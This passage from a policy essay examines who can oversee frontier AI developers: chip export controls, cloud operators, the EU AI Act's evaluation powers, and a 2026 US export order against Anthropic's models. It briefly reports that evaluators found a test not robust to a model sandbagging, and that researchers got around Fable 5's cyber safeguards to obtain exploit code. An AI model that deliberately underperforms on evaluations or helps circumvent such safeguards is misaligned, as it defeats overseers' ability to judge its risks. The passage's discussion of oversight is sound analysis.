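That is a lot of leakage for a physical good with few makers, but the controls can still matter if China can't easily replace the chips that don't get through. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main alternative supplier, to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

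### Cloud operators as record keepers and enforcers

Neither a building inspector nor a licensing officer knows much about what is running on the chips, but the data centre operator knows more. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes using operators as intermediaries between governments and developers, as banks are already used in preventing money laundering and airlines in passenger security.

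Heim and colleagues would give the operator four jobs: protecting weights and other secrets from theft, keeping records of who uses large amounts of compute, verifying customers' identities and some of what they are doing, and cutting off customers who break the rules. Operators already collect much of the necessary information for billing. Heim and colleagues think that billing records and basic technical data are probably enough to tell, without reading the customer's code, whether a customer is training a large model or serving a finished one, and how much compute the job has used.

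But the operator can't currently tell what data a customer used to train a model, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, unless the customer shares its code and data. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing" will eventually let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else. Until then, an operator could report that a very large training run took place last month but not whether the resulting model is dangerous.

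Their case study was US Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which called for American operators to identify their foreign customers and report any who trained highly capable models. The order was an attempt to oversee foreign developers through the companies that rent them chips. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, which shows how quickly such a scheme can end when it depends on one government.

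Regulation should be easier because there are few operators. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Some of them also develop frontier models or have close ties to companies that do, so an operator might have to keep records on itself or a partner. Heim and colleagues want the rules to cover a company's internal use for this reason. They also warn that developers could move to countries with laxer rules unless many governments adopt the scheme. All five companies are American, so the US government could set up most of the scheme alone, whereas a host state would often be giving orders to the local branch of a foreign company.

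### Where the compute is, and why governments pay for more

Epoch AI's October 2026 figures, which rely on customs records, show that 72 per cent of the AI compute acquired since 2022 ended up in the United States, about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself, and the remaining 18 per cent or so elsewhere. The American lead is growing. The United States' share of new compute reached 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on the same analysis. China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number, but many of them are weaker models.

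An earlier count by Epoch AI instead measured the performance of large clusters by location. In May 2025 it put the United States at about three-quarters of the total and China at 15 per cent. Germany, Japan and France, once leaders in scientific supercomputing, had only marginal shares. Many countries have even less. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) cites a census of public cloud chips that divides the world into a "Compute North" able to develop AI, a "Compute South" that can mostly just run it, and a "Compute Desert" with no meaningful compute.

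Governments outside the two leaders are spending public money to catch up. *Sovereign AI* reports that the IndiaAI Mission has a budget of about 10,000 crore rupees, or $1.14 billion, for national computing infrastructure and for models that work in India's many languages. India's data-centre policy says that hosting at home protects national interests. In December 2024, Canada announced a compute strategy worth up to C$2 billion to give its researchers and companies domestic computing capacity. In February 2025, the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories", very large data centres for training models. Its later action plan presents domestic data centres and clouds as essential for European sovereignty, according to *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a study of 775 data-centre projects outside the United States. The study also warns that jurisdiction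 over a data centre does not necessarily bring control of it.

These sums are small compared with what is needed. A single large data centre can cost several billion dollars, so India's whole programme, which also has to pay for models, would not buy one. Much of the money also goes back to foreign suppliers. CSET notes that India still depends on Nvidia and AMD for chips and on American companies for much of its cloud, and that France is building domestic capacity in partnership with Nvidia. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, compared 117 policy documents with what countries have, and found that the documents tend to cover language models and capital investment but leave out materials, chip packaging and networking hardware.

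Governments mostly justify these programmes on grounds of economic growth, security and less dependence on foreigners, and hardly ever as a way to supervise a foreign developer. The programmes are therefore good evidence that governments value having hardware on their soil, but weak evidence that they see it as a tool of oversight.

### What the view puts first and what it predicts

The host state relies mainly on domestic sovereignty, its authority and control inside its own territory. It also needs Westphalian sovereignty, or another government could overrule its orders about the data centre. The supplier state relies mainly on interdependence sovereignty. Krasner used that term for a government's control of its own borders, but the foreign direct product rule extends US control to shipments from Taiwan to China. When the rule works, it gives the United States influence over what other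 states may do with machines in their own territory, which somewhat weakens their Westphalian sovereignty.

International legal sovereignty comes last because a state can cut power to a data centre on its territory, or refuse an export licence for chips, without another state's agreement. This kind of sovereignty would matter more if the United States had to persuade the Dutch and Taiwanese governments at every step.

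The view makes some predictions that other accounts of oversight would not. A state that withholds chips or electricity should be able to change a developer's plans even if it employs no one who understands AI. If a skilled regulator without compute wants to stop a training run and the state with the chips wants it to continue, the run should go ahead. Moving a developer's headquarters should change little if the developer keeps using the same data centres. And governments that build large amounts of compute should gain a say over the models that foreign companies train there. If several governments pay for that compute and gain no such say, the case for the host state would be seriously weakened.

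The two forms of the view differ on who would win a dispute between host and supplier. The host should win in the first week because it can turn off the machines, but the supplier should do better over several years because the host will need new chips.

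## The case that the capacity to audit and enforce can replace territorial reach

State B has good examiners but no compute, so it plays little part in a contest between the host of the chips and their supplier. But it does have customers the developer wants. Some scholars argue that a government with a large market and a competent regulator can set terms for a foreign company without controlling any of its machines, because the company would rather accept the terms than lose the sales. Their main example is the European Union.

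### The Brussels effect

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this kind of power in *The Brussels Effect* (2012), which argues that the EU can spread its rules abroad without international institutions or the cooperation of other states. In an interview, *The European Union in a globalised world* (2021), she describes two versions of the effect. In the de facto version, companies adapt to EU rules to sell there, then follow them elsewhere because maintaining several standards costs more than maintaining one. In the de jure version, foreign governments pass similar laws, sometimes because their exporters already comply and lobby for them. The de facto version matters more for overseeing a foreign developer because the company changes its conduct whether or not its home government agrees.

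Bradford gives five conditions, and all of them must hold.

1. The market is so large and wealthy that global companies can't afford to stay out of it.
2. The government has regulatory capacity. It has to build this deliberately, because a big market doesn't produce a good regulator by itself.
3. The government has the political will to make strict rules. In Bradford's account the United States had the market and the capacity but, for about three decades, not the will.
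4. The rules apply to an inelastic target, meaning one that can't move away. Capital can leave a country that regulates banks harshly, but consumers mostly stay where they live.
5. The company's product or conduct is non-divisible, meaning that the company finds it impossible or unprofitable to keep a different standard for each market.

The fifth condition is the most important to the theory because it explains why some rules spread and others don't. The obstacle to splitting can be legal, as with a global merger, which can't go ahead in one country and not in another. It can also be technical, when engineers can't separate the service for one region from the rest, or economic, when they could separate it but the company would lose economies of scale.

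### Do the conditions hold for frontier AI?

The EU is a big market for most products, but a developer will weigh the profit it makes there against the cost of complying with the rules. A company that releases its model weights for free may make no profit in Europe, in which case the size of the market gives the EU little leverage over it.

The EU's regulatory capacity is real but new. The body in charge, the AI Office within the European Commission (the EU's executive), gained its enforcement powers in August 2026. At the time, the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) listed a supporting panel of 60 independent experts that had only recently met for the first time, an Oxford computer scientist as lead scientific adviser, and a secure channel for whistleblowers. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), a commentary from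 the Brussels think tank CEPS, argues that the office still needs to be able to test models for offensive cyber abilities itself rather than rely on developers' reports.

Examiners are scarce too. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, wants strict rules on evaluators' independence. Yet in its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) it asked the Commission to let people move straight from a developer into an evaluator's job until August 2028, because so few others are qualified. The European Medicines Agency, by contrast, restricts experts who worked for a drug company in the previous three years, which is practical because its field is much older.

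The EU's AI Act imposes duties found in few other laws. Anyone who brings one of the most advanced models to the EU market must test it, assess and reduce its "systemic risks", report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. Ben Crum, a political scientist in Amsterdam, nonetheless finds in *Brussels effect or experimentalism* (2025) that the Act is very procedural and open-ended. It mostly requires companies to assess risks, and leaves them to argue with the AI Office about how much risk reduction is enough. A regulator without good examiners would probably lose many of those arguments.

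The view looks strongest on the fourth condition. A developer can move its chips from Finland to Texas and its engineers from Paris to San Francisco, but its French customers stay in France. A state where the developer sells therefore keeps its leverage for as long as the developer wants to sell there, unlike a state that hosts a data centre, which loses its leverage when the developer moves the work elsewhere.

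Downloadable weights are the exception. After the Chinese company DeepSeek launched its model in January 2025, Italy banned the app within 72 hours, but as CEPS points out, anyone could still download the weights. CEPS therefore wants the EU to place duties on the platforms that distribute model weights.

Non-divisibility holds for training but mostly fails for release. Suppose a developer makes €5 billion a year in profit, €1 billion of it in Europe. If a European rule on training costs €100 million to follow and a separate model for Europe would cost €2 billion, the developer will apply the rule to its only model, which it sells everywhere. If the rule instead requires a three-month wait before release, waiting everywhere would cost about €1.25 billion and waiting only in Europe would cost €250 million, so the developer will launch elsewhere first.

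The other duties fall between these two. Once a company has tested a set of weights for dangerous abilities, the results hold in every country that uses those weights, so a European demand for tests benefits other countries without further testing. Filters and usage limits are easier to vary by country. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect* (2026), an opinion article in The Brussels Times, notes that some American firms have already responded to other EU digital laws by redesigning only their European services.

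The evidence on whether the AI Act is spreading is mixed. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) predicted a de facto effect, especially among large American technology companies with "high-risk" systems. The Act uses that term for particular uses of AI, not for frontier models as such. The EU has since postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so the prediction remains largely untested.

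The Brussels Times article cites a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of almost 3,000 companies. Of those that mention the Act in their disclosures, nearly half have their headquarters outside the EU, most often in the United States. But a company can mention the Act because it has to obey it in Europe, without changing what it does elsewhere. The de jure effect looks weak so far. *Burying the Brussels Effect*, from the transatlantic policy think tank CEPA, found only Canada and Brazil drafting similar frameworks, apart from two laws in Peru.

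Crum doubts the comparison with the EU's data protection law that Bradford's supporters often cite. Privacy law dealt with fairly familiar harms, whereas regulators don't yet know which AI rules will work, so he expects them to watch and copy one another instead of following the EU. This is a good objection to the idea that the EU sets rules for the world, but a weaker one to the narrower claim that it can oversee the companies that sell there. The EU can ask a developer for its test results even if no other government copies its law.

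### How the AI Act applies to a provider with nothing in the Union

The Act calls the company responsible for a model its "provider", meaning whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. *Article 2*, in the Future of Life Institute's edition, covers providers who place general-purpose models on the Union market whether or not their offices are in the Union, and the location of the chips doesn't matter either.

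"Placing on the market" means making the model available in the Union for the first time in the course of business, whether for payment or free. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines interprets this broadly to include offering the model through a download, a cloud service, an app or an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. Internal use also counts if it is essential to a service for third parties or affects the rights of people in the Union. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

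A developer that supplies other companies can avoid the duties the EU AI Act places on providers. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes a developer that sells its model to a firm outside the Union, which builds it into a product and sells that product in Europe. The developer normally counts as the provider, but if it has clearly excluded use in the Union, the other firm becomes the provider and takes on the duties. That firm probably knows much less about how the model was made.

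Although release triggers the Act, the duty to notify the Commission can begin during training, at least if the company intends to sell the model in Europe. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will. The Act exempts research and testing before release, which complicates any attempt at further oversight during training.

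A provider from outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative in the Union before release. Under Article 54, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, this person or firm checks that the provider has drawn up its technical documentation, keeps a copy for ten years and answers the AI Office's requests. If the representative has reason to think that the provider is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. Providers of free, open-source models don't need a representative unless the model poses systemic risk. The arrangement gives EU regulators a contact in the Union and a set of documents, but no control over the model itself.

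The Commission has three main powers over the provider, which it sets out in its online edition of the Act.

Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can request the provider's documentation and any further information it needs to judge compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose and set a deadline.

Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model, either because the documents were not enough to judge compliance or to investigate systemic risks, for example after a warning from the scientific panel. The Office must first consult the board of member states. The Commission can appoint outside experts and request access through an API or by "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

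*Article 93* allows the Commission to ask a provider to comply with its basic duties, to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has found, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the provider offers during talks to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter.

A provider that intentionally or negligently refuses any of this, or sends misleading information, risks a fine. Article 101 sets the maximum at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. Because the percentage applies to worldwide turnover, a company can't shrink the fine by selling less in Europe. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

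None of these powers requires a European official to enter a foreign data centre. The provider's own staff would provide the access, and the penalty would fall on its sales and assets in Europe. If Dodge is right about Microsoft's emails in Ireland, this arrangement isn't enforcement on another state's territory. But if a company has no assets in the Union and is willing to leave, the Commission faces the same limit as State B and can only keep the model out.

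### What Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 added

The AI Act left open how an evaluation would work in practice. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specified this on 20 July 2026 and entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute.

In outline, an evaluation under Article 2 of the regulation would begin with a Commission decision that names the parts of the model to be examined, the technical means and the deadline. The Commission can also set minimum speeds so that a provider can't obstruct the tests with a slow connection. Access can include the weights, the source code, the hosting infrastructure, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while it runs, and it can extend to everything the provider's own employees can reach. The provider must ensure that no technical restriction materially impedes the work, and the Commission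 may tell it to switch off logs that would record what the examiners do.

Examiners want this much access because a model's answers alone can mislead them. The Future of Life Institute cites a 2025 test of OpenAI's o3 model in which METR, an independent evaluator, reported that its set-up was "not robust to sandbagging by the model". Sandbagging means doing badly on purpose, and examiners who see only the answers may be unable to tell it from inability. The company could also mislead examiners by watching the tests and adjusting the model to pass them, which the logging rule is meant to prevent.

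The Commission's fastest power is in Article 5(3). Before it opens formal proceedings, it may order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. It needs a prima facie finding of an infringement (evidence that on its face points to one) and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. If an agency had to finish an investigation first, the model could easily be off sale by then.

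### What the industry asked for and what it got

The Commission published a draft in March 2026, which PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026), a trade news report, quotes at length. CCIA Europe, an association of computer, communications and internet companies, objected to much of it the following month in its *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026). ("GPAI" stands for general-purpose AI.)

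| Subject | What CCIA Europe wanted | Draft, March 2026 | Final text, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | API access first, anything deeper as a last resort | Weights, code, infrastructure and all employee-level access | The same list, but access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation" |
| Logs of the examiners' work | No power to switch them off | Provider may have to "disable and remove" them | Provider may have to disable them |
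| Interim measures | Delete, or add a right to be heard and require a "direct and immediate" risk | Allowed before proceedings open | Still allowed, on the same grounds |
| Time to answer preliminary findings | Four weeks, or up to two months in complex cases | At least 14 days | At least 21 days |
| Length of the answer | A waiver of the limit for complex cases | 50 pages | 50 pages |
| Outside experts | A formal right to object to an appointment | No such right | Provider may submit reasoned observations, and the Commission may dismiss the expert |
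| Closed cases | Reopen only on significant new evidence | Reopen "at any time" | Those words are gone, but the list of grounds for reopening is still open-ended |

The companies won concessions on procedure, but the Commission kept nearly all of its powers. One change left the companies slightly worse off. CCIA Europe had complained that the list of access types did not seem exhaustive, and the final text states that access is "not limited to" what employees have.

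CCIA Europe argues that an implementing regulation can't create powers that the Act doesn't contain. This argument is not very convincing on access. Article 92 already mentions source code, which CCIA Europe omits when it quotes the article, and weights are plausibly another "appropriate technical means". The Act also doesn't always make evaluation a last resort. The AI Office must try documents first when checking compliance, but not when investigating systemic risk.

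The argument is stronger on interim measures. According to CCIA Europe, the Act and the EU's general law on market surveillance grant the power to order them only over AI systems, the finished products, and not over the models inside them. The Commission can reply that Article 93 already lets it ask a provider to withdraw a model, but an order based on a preliminary view, before proceedings have opened, goes further than a request. Article 101 also doesn't list breach of an interim measure as a ground for a fine, so the Commission would have to bring the breach under one of the existing grounds. A developer with a profitable model would have good reason to challenge an interim measure in court.

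The preamble to the AI Act, as reproduced in Springlex (2024), already gives model providers the procedural rights in the market surveillance law, including the right to be heard. Providers can claim those rights even though Article 5(3) doesn't mention them.

The Future of Life Institute, by contrast, had asked for broader powers, with little more success. It wanted the Commission to be able to order interim measures after proceedings open as well, to publish summaries of its findings and to examine models without their safeguards. The final text does require experts to declare their interests. It doesn't mention models without safeguards, but its open-ended wording on access could cover them.

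### Access through expertise instead of law

In another version of this view, a developer may give a government tester access to its model without the threat of fines, because the tester's findings are useful. The usual example is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests frontier models that developers choose to share. CEPS reports that UK AISI found a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos completed expert-level cybersecurity tasks more than 70 per cent of the time.

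A developer has several reasons to cooperate. It would much rather have a discreet tester find a flaw before release than have a criminal find it afterwards. Government examiners may know things about weapons or cyberattacks that a company can't lawfully learn, so they can ask questions that its own staff wouldn't think of. A favourable result also carries more weight with customers and other governments than the company's own word. Crum argues that regulation in general partly benefits companies, because they can't create enough trust in AI by themselves.

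The relationship between tester and developer could grow stronger over time, because a tester that finds real faults and keeps the developer's secrets gives it reason to return with its next model and show more of it. A leak or a clumsy press release could end the arrangement. Under such an arrangement, a small country with highly skilled examiners might see more of a model than a large one with a statute and mediocre staff. Capacity would then be growing into authority, as Newman describes.

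This argument is weaker because the developer decides how much the tester sees. External evaluators usually get only API access, according to research cited by the Future of Life Institute. CEPS complains that the EU's own cybersecurity agency spent weeks petitioning for access to Mythos. Companies also cooperate most readily when the findings do them little harm. Access alone therefore doesn't show that the tester has authority in Lake's sense.

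A regulator can combine the two versions. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as the AI Office's first tool of choice, with formal powers kept for cases where talking isn't enough. A developer that knows a formal demand may follow has more reason to be frank. But it may also bring its lawyers to every meeting, a problem that a purely voluntary tester avoids.

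### Which sovereignty this relies on, and what should follow

The view relies mainly on domestic sovereignty, meaning a market state's authority over sales on its territory and the skill of its regulator. It needs interdependence sovereignty only to block a service whose provider refuses to comply. International legal sovereignty matters little, since Bradford stresses that the EU doesn't have to persuade other governments to agree. The voluntary version depends little on any of the four, because a skilled tester needs only the developer's consent.

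Westphalian sovereignty matters more than the theory's supporters tend to admit, because the market state has to withstand foreign governments that object to how it treats their companies. Crum reports that American pressure, together with complaints from European firms and politicians, led the Commission to consider pausing the Act's implementation in 2025.

Bradford calls the Brussels effect peaceful because it works through market incentives rather than coercion. Krasner might disagree, since the effect resembles the "go it alone" power that he counts as coercion between states. A developer that preferred the old rules must now accept the new ones or lose the European market.

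If this view is right, a developer would open its records, and if necessary its weights, to a large market's regulator even when all its chips are elsewhere. Moving its data centres would not change this, but a fall in its European profits would make it less cooperative. European rules on training and testing would improve models for everybody, while strict rules on release would mostly delay launches in Europe. Developers that publish their weights and earn nothing in Europe would be the hardest to influence.

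If the voluntary version is right, developers will also keep inviting good testers back after an unwelcome finding. If they invite only testers who report nothing unwelcome, the testers have access but very little authority. The hardest case for the legal version would be a developer that would give up the European market rather than hand over its weights.

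## The case that the developer's home government outranks both

The argument for ranking the home state above both the host and the market is that a developer would have the most trouble leaving it. A developer that dislikes European rules can stop selling in Europe, and one that dislikes its host can rent chips elsewhere, but leaving the country where it has its headquarters, its executives and most of its engineers would be much harder. The home government can also give orders to the company, whose staff carry them out wherever the model runs, so it doesn't need to enter a foreign data centre or block a foreign sale.

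The argument's legal basis is the nationality principle, and the home government can enforce its rules within its own territory. If the argument is right, a developer can't escape any of its home government's authority by training in a data centre abroad, but it could escape much of it by moving its headquarters. Someone who thinks control of chips matters most would expect the opposite.

### Reaching data abroad through the company

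Congress wrote this method into a statute when it ended the dispute over emails Microsoft stored in Ireland. The Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act of 2018 covers companies that provide communication or cloud services. When American authorities obtain a valid warrant or order, such a company must hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is inside or outside the United States. Foreign companies that do enough business in the country can also fall under the Act, but American companies that provide these services can't avoid it.

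The provider can ask a judge to cancel or narrow the order if the customer is a foreigner living abroad and disclosure would break the law of a country that has a data agreement with the United States under the Act. Britain and Australia have such agreements. Customers from other countries have weaker protection.

For frontier AI, the Act is mostly useful for obtaining information. Suppose a French developer stores its weights with an American operator in Finland. American prosecutors with a warrant could in principle demand a copy from the operator's headquarters without asking Finland or France. But they would need evidence of a crime, and the Act gives them no power to stop a training run or withdraw a model.

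### Weaponized interdependence

*Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, supplied the broader theory. Most of the money and information in global networks passes through a few hubs. Farrell and Newman argue that a state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect"). The state also needs domestic institutions that can use the hub, including laws that let officials give the hub orders.

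Their main example is SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries messages between banks. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's records by subpoena, which it could do because SWIFT kept a copy in a data centre in Virginia. In 2012, under American and European pressure, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks.

In *Underground Empire* (2023), Farrell and Newman trace the use of the same method in semiconductors and in the American campaign against the Chinese company Huawei. In their essay *The Weaponized World Economy* (2025), they warn that other states have learned it, notably China with its controls on rare earths.

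The theory fits frontier AI well, since a few developers serve most of the world and each can switch off its own service. But it doesn't always favour the home state. SWIFT was based in Belgium, yet the United States got its records through a data centre on American soil. The home state has the advantage only if the company itself is the hub. The developer of a model with secret weights probably is the hub, because no one else can lawfully run a copy without its permission.

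### Eighteen days in June 2026

The clearest test so far concerns two models from Anthropic, a developer in San Francisco. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of partners who used it to defend computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share an underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and rents computing capacity to it, then found a way around some of those safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code that exploited one of them.

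An official told reporters for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had first tried, without success, to get Anthropic to pause the release. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the company received a letter signed by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required it to get a licence before exporting either model or giving any foreign national access, including foreigners living in the United States and its own foreign employees. The department gave the company 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), a law firm's analysis. It had also threatened criminal charges, if the headline of PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* is accurate.

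Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. It objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that a narrow bypass did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It later reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. The government's side thought the problem was far more serious. Rozenshtein (2026) reports in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, said the bypass could make a cyber weapon operable.

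Two weeks of daily talks followed. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions and their foreign employees. His letter didn't mention Fable, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). On the same day, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to only a small group of partners because the government had asked it to.

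On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls, and Anthropic restored Fable worldwide the next day. According to *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models and fix them, to work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick also reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

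Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases, though it admits that more harmless coding requests are now blocked too. The company put the filter on the version it sells everywhere, so programmers in Nairobi and Lyon get more refusals because of a dispute between Anthropic and the US government. The US government produced this effect abroad with one letter, whereas the EU needs a large market and non-divisible products to produce a similar one.

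### Was using the model an export?

The letter was an "is-informed" letter, in which BIS, the Commerce Department's licensing office, tells one company privately that it needs a licence for a particular transaction. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a general rule needs. BIS had used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), but no earlier letter had been nearly as broad.

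Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two authorities that Lutnick cited. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Section 744.22(b) is an odd basis for an order that also covered Canadians and Danes, and Mayer Brown finds no precedent for using it worldwide.

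The word "export" poses a deeper problem. Under the regulations, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States has exported it to that person's home country. Lawyers call this a deemed export. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that such a rule might cover.

| What Commerce might control | Whom it would affect | How well export law fits |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Foreign employees who handle them, but not ordinary users | Well, since the weights are the technology itself |
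| Dangerous outputs, such as code for an attack | Users who get such answers past the filters | Arguably, if the output is information needed to build or use a controlled item |
| Any use of the running model | Every foreign user | Poorly, since the user never receives the model |

Lutnick chose the broadest option, and earlier advice from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) counts against him. In an advisory opinion, BIS (2009) told a company that providing computing capacity over the internet was a service and not an export, because the provider sent the customer no software or technology. The provider therefore didn't have to ask about customers' nationality. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied the same reasoning to foreigners who used a program on an American server without downloading it. BIS gave three such opinions between 2009 and 2014, and companies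 that sell software online have relied on them ever since.

*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review blog essay, adds an argument based on how export rules treat ordinary programs. Giving a foreigner in the United States a program's source code, which people can read, is a deemed export, but giving them the compiled program is not, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code. Commerce might reply that a rival can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. But the possibility of laborious copying didn't make compiled programs controlled technology, so it is hard to see why it should make a chatbot controlled technology.

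The opinions protect Anthropic less than they seem to. The 2009 opinion concerned a provider that couldn't see what its customers were running, whereas an AI model generates the answer itself, which can include technical instructions. In 2014 BIS conceded that technology might cross the border even when software did not. This strengthens Commerce's case for restricting dangerous outputs, but it hardly justifies cutting off a Canadian who wants a contract summarised.

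BIS also had a separate, narrower rule, which the 2009 opinion mentions. Americans need a licence for any service that they know will directly help certain countries build missiles, even if the service isn't an export. This rule rests almost entirely on the nationality principle, but it applies only when the provider knows what the customer is doing.

Congress seems to share the doubts. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote use, which would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power. Two Democrats and two Republicans then asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process that the statute requires for emerging technologies (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). At a hearing in July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler said that no interagency review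 had taken place and that "is-informed" letters didn't require one (S&P Global, 2026). His answer covers the regulation on letters but doesn't settle what the statute requires.

### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Anthropic didn't challenge the order in court, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued in Washington on 23 June. Legion is American, but some of its programmers are Canadians working in Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) quotes the company's claim of "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm. Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), and argued that the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act allows. It asked the court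 to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction in the meantime.

Commerce withdrew the licence requirement a week later. Legion got its access back, and the court had no order left to cancel. American judges usually dismiss a case as moot then, but Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the requirement, which gives Legion an argument for continuing. It is unclear what happened to the suit afterwards, and the court does not seem to have ruled on whether access is an export. The next developer to receive such a letter will therefore know little more about its legality than Anthropic did.

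### How the allies reacted

The order made no exception for allies. British officials asked for one and were told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable's safeguards before release, lost access to both models while it was still evaluating them. The EU had just been offered access to Mythos after weeks of negotiation. The order took that away within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Brussels then raised the matter with the White House instead of Anthropic.

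The European Commission and Canada used mild language in public. *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports a Commission spokesman's statement that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners". *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI* (Gillies and Ma, 2026) quotes Carney as saying, "It is never a good idea to have one option." He said that nobody had done anything wrong, but that Canada and others would be at fault if they didn't learn from the episode and diversify.

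Commentators disagreed about whether this was the "kill switch" that Europeans had long feared. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5 & Mythos 5* says it was, and cites Adobe's suspension of services in Venezuela in 2019 after an American executive order. Christakis (2026), in *The Anthropic episode*, replies that the order may have been misguided but should not be read as a deliberate move against Europe or any other ally. He is probably right about the motive, since the order also cut off every American user. But Carney's worry doesn't depend on motive, because a Toronto hospital that loses its software has the same problem whether or not Washington meant to cut it off.

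### Whose sovereignty was affected?

No American official entered foreign territory, and Commerce gave no orders to anyone in Canada or France. By Krasner's strict definition, those countries therefore lost no Westphalian sovereignty. Their laws and institutions worked on 13 June as they had the day before. A government that forbids its companies to sell something abroad is using authority over those companies, and the foreign buyers have no right to the goods.

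The answer is less comfortable for a country that may have hosted copies of the models. Anthropic also sells its models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which have data centres on several continents. If a copy of Fable ran in Frankfurt, the US government decided that machines in Germany would stop running it, and Germany was in the same position as State A.

The compromise would be clearer if the United States attached conditions to access. Semafor reports that American officials worried about Mythos reaching partners too close to China, apparently including a South Korean telecoms company. Suppose the United States had told South Korea that Korean institutions would get Mythos back only if the country changed its rules on Chinese suppliers. As with chip licences, whether that was a contract or coercion would depend on whether Korea could do without the model or already depended on it.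 The "trusted partners" scheme that governments discussed at the G7 summit in June could become either.

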